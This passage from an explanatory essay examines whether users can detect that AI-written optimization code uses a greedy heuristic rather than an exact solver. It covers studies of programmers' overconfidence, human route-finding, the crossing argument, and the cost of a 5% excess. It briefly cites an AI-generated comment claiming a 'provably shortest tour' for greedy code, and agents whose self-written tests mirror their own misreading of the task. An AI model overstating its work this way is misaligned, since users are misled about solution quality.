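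The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. People were more confident if they trusted the tool, or if they thought they could have done the task alone. A user can therefore feel sure of an answer after a check that could not have found the error. The study relies on people's memories of a single task, and some may have done checks they didn't mention.

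Reading the code is the most common check that could directly expose a greedy routine, but people are not very good at finding errors this way. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result, and the programmers had to decide whether it was correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

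Some of the assertions came with comments in plain English, which did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and they raised the programmers' average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment. The nearest-neighbor function shown earlier ended with the comment "provably shortest tour", and this experiment suggests that such a comment could make readers more confident but no better at judging the code. Spotting a greedy loop is a different task from judging an assertion, though, and may be easier for someone who has seen one before.

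Some evidence is more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated data analyses. The analysts began by asking what the tool had done, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the results made sense. People who start with the method have a fair chance of noticing a substituted heuristic, because the substitution is visible there.

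### Whether people can see that a route is too long

Delivery routes are a special case because a user can look at them on a map. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, asked people to find the shortest tour through 10 or 20 points. The participants' tours came within about 1% of the estimated optimum, while even the best nearest-neighbor tours averaged 7.3% above it. Other people who later tried the same problems averaged 2.7% above the optimum for 10 points and 8.2% for 20.

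People also do well on somewhat larger problems. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, report that untrained adults reliably beat simple tour-building rules on problems with up to 60 points. *Planning Your Route* cites research showing that the gap between people's tours and the optimum grows very slowly with the number of points. In Acuña and Parada (2010), *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, 28 people worked on 28 problems and were told the length of each tour they drew, but they could not learn from the length alone whether a shorter tour existed.

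These experiments tested whether people can find a short tour, not whether they can recognize that a given tour is too long. Ormerod and Chronicle came closer to testing recognition in 1999, when they showed people tours that were already drawn. Participants rated shorter tours as "better figures", which suggests some sense of quality. But a user who sees only one route has to decide whether a better one exists, and a rating of its shape can't settle that.

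A user could still use this ability by sketching a route for 20 stops and comparing its length with the program's. If the sketch is shorter, the program's route is not optimal, but if the sketch is longer, the user learns very little about whether the program's route is optimal.

A crossing is visible proof that a tour is not optimal, provided that distances are straight lines. Suppose the links A–C and B–D cross at a point X. Going directly from A to B is shorter than going through X, and the same is true from C to D. The two trips through X are together exactly as long as the two crossing links, so

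AB + CD < AC + BD.

Replacing the crossing links with A–B and C–D therefore shortens the tour. If this would split the tour into two loops, using A–D and B–C instead also shortens it, by the same argument.

Nearest-neighbor tours can easily contain crossings, so a user who looks at the map may notice one. But a tour without crossings can still be too long. A full 2-Opt search removes every crossing, yet its tours still averaged 4.9% above the lower bound in Johnson and McGeoch's tests. Looking at the map would therefore expose some greedy routes, but few that local search has already improved.

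People's skill at finding short tours probably doesn't extend to rosters or budgets. When Chronicle and colleagues asked people to find the longest tour instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, attribute people's success with ordinary tours mainly to perception. A nurse roster is a table of names, and one that grants 17 requests looks much like one that grants 20.

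### Why a user might not look for a gap

The simplest reason not to check for optimality is that the answer works. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in debugging, where running the code was the only reported check in 31 of 88 accounts. Many researchers were satisfied once the error message was gone. A manager might likewise stop checking once a roster has no empty shifts. This is an inference, but the situations are alike, and the DecompGym audit showed that output can pass even careful checks.

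Users may also not check because the new plan is better than the old one, though this reason is entirely inferred. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues say that people still solve most optimization problems by hand, so a typical user would be comparing the greedy plan with a manual one, and a greedy program that weighs hundreds of options can easily do better. *OptiChat* (2025) states, as an observation and not a measurement, that practitioners often see optimization models as black boxes and are unsure whether to trust solutions that depart from familiar heuristics. If that is right, a greedy plan could raise fewer questions than the optimal one, because it looks like something a planner would have done.

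Users tend to lack a reference optimum because anyone who already knew the best value would have less need for the program. O'Brien and colleagues found that only 7.5% of accounts mentioned a comparison with a known result, but they did not measure how often the others had no such result available. A user without a known result could compare the program's answer with a relaxation bound instead, but would have to know that bounds exist.

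Users' expertise is harder to assess. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 81% of Gurobi's commercial users had advanced degrees, and 49% of those had a degree in operations research. The survey covered people who already use solvers, so it is an inference that people who ask an AI system for an integer program often lack this training and can't judge the code they get back. Developers seem to use AI mostly for familiar work, since 67% of those in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) generate code in areas they know. Someone who can't write an integer program is in a weaker position to judge the code than these developers are.

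General programming experience may do little to help users check for optimality. O'Brien and colleagues found that experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners. Experience mainly affected confidence. People with less than about four years of programming tended to rate the AI tool above themselves, while people with more tended to rate themselves above the tool. Either group's experience may not have included optimization.

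*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments outside optimization by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with a decision when checking the AI's advice took less effort or when more was at stake. This suggests that people will skip an exact solver run if it takes hours. Run time can be a real obstacle, since Gurobi failed to prove optimality within an hour on about half of FrontierOR's large instances. The price of a license is a weaker reason to skip the run, because CP-SAT is free.

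Users may check less when an agent has already tested its own work, although nobody seems to have measured this for optimization. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *VERAS* that passing such tests does not ensure a good solution. An agent that misreads the task, for example by taking "optimal" to mean only "valid", can build the same mistake into both the program and its tests.

### What a 5% excess costs

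Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on deliveries and its plans cost 5% more than the cheapest possible ones. The cheapest plans would cost about $9.52 million ($10 million/1.05), so the company overspends by about $476,000 a year, or $2.4 million over five years. If it makes a new plan every week, the excess is only about $9,200 in a weekly bill of $192,000, and ordinary changes in demand could easily make that hard to notice.

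The company might even be pleased. If its old manual plans cost $11 million a year, the new program saves $1 million, and the manager who commissioned it can report a success. An optimal plan would have saved $1.48 million, so the company received about two thirds of the possible saving.

A check that costs $50,000 in staff time and software would pay for itself in less than six weeks if it led to optimal plans. Nobody knows about the excess beforehand, but even if the company thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its plans are 5% too expensive, and that otherwise they are optimal, the check is still worth $95,000 on average in the first year. For a single purchase of $10,000, the same 5% excess is $476, which may not cover a day of an analyst's time.

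### When uncertain data matter more than the gap

A planner may reply that the data are too rough for a small gap to matter. If the demand forecast could be wrong by 10%, closing a 1% optimality gap seems pointless. This is often a good argument, but it depends on whether errors in the data could change which plan is better.

Errors that affect every plan equally don't change the ranking. For example, an optimal plan might have an estimated cost of 100 and a greedy plan 105. If all costs turn out 10% higher, the plans cost 110 and 115.5, and the greedy plan is still 5% more expensive.

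Errors that affect the plans differently can reverse the order. In the worst case, the optimal plan's cost is too low by some fraction e and the greedy plan's cost is too high by the same fraction. The greedy plan is then really cheaper if

105(1 − e) < 100(1 + e),

which happens once e exceeds 2.4%. But two plans for the same deliveries often have many routes in common, and errors on those routes cancel out. If the shared routes cost 80, the comparison is between the remaining 25 and 20, and the errors must exceed 11% before the order can change. A general statement that "the data are only good to 10%" therefore doesn't settle the matter.

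An exact solver also tends to pick plans whose costs are underestimated. Suppose many plans would each cost 100, but their estimates range from 95 to 105. The solver picks the plan estimated at 95. A greedy plan estimated at 100 then appears about 5% worse, although the company would pay the same for either. When many plans are nearly equal and each estimate has its own error, a small gap may be mostly due to those errors.

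Uncertain constraints can favor the greedy answer more strongly. In the knapsack example, items B and C fill the capacity of 10 exactly. If either weighs slightly more than its listed 5, only one will fit, and the value drops from 14 to 7. Item A weighs 6, so it has room to spare, and it is worth 9. Let p be the probability that B and C are too heavy together. Their expected value is 14 − 7p, which is below 9 only if p is more than about 71%. If the carrier would reject the whole overweight load, the expected value is 14(1 − p), and A is the better choice once p exceeds about 36%.

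Even then, a greedy routine is the wrong remedy, because it left the spare room by accident. A user who is worried about the weights can lower the limit to 9.5 and solve the new problem exactly. The optimal packing is then A, and the user knows that it leaves spare room because of the lower limit.

The argument from rough data is weakest when the important numbers are exact, such as contract prices, legal limits on working hours or the widths of ordered pieces. It also depends on somebody knowing that the gap is small. A planner with a proved gap of 1% and forecasts that could be off by 10% can reasonably stop optimizing and spend the money on better forecasts. With a greedy routine and no bound, the gap might be 1% or 40%, so the planner can't tell whether it is larger than the forecast error.
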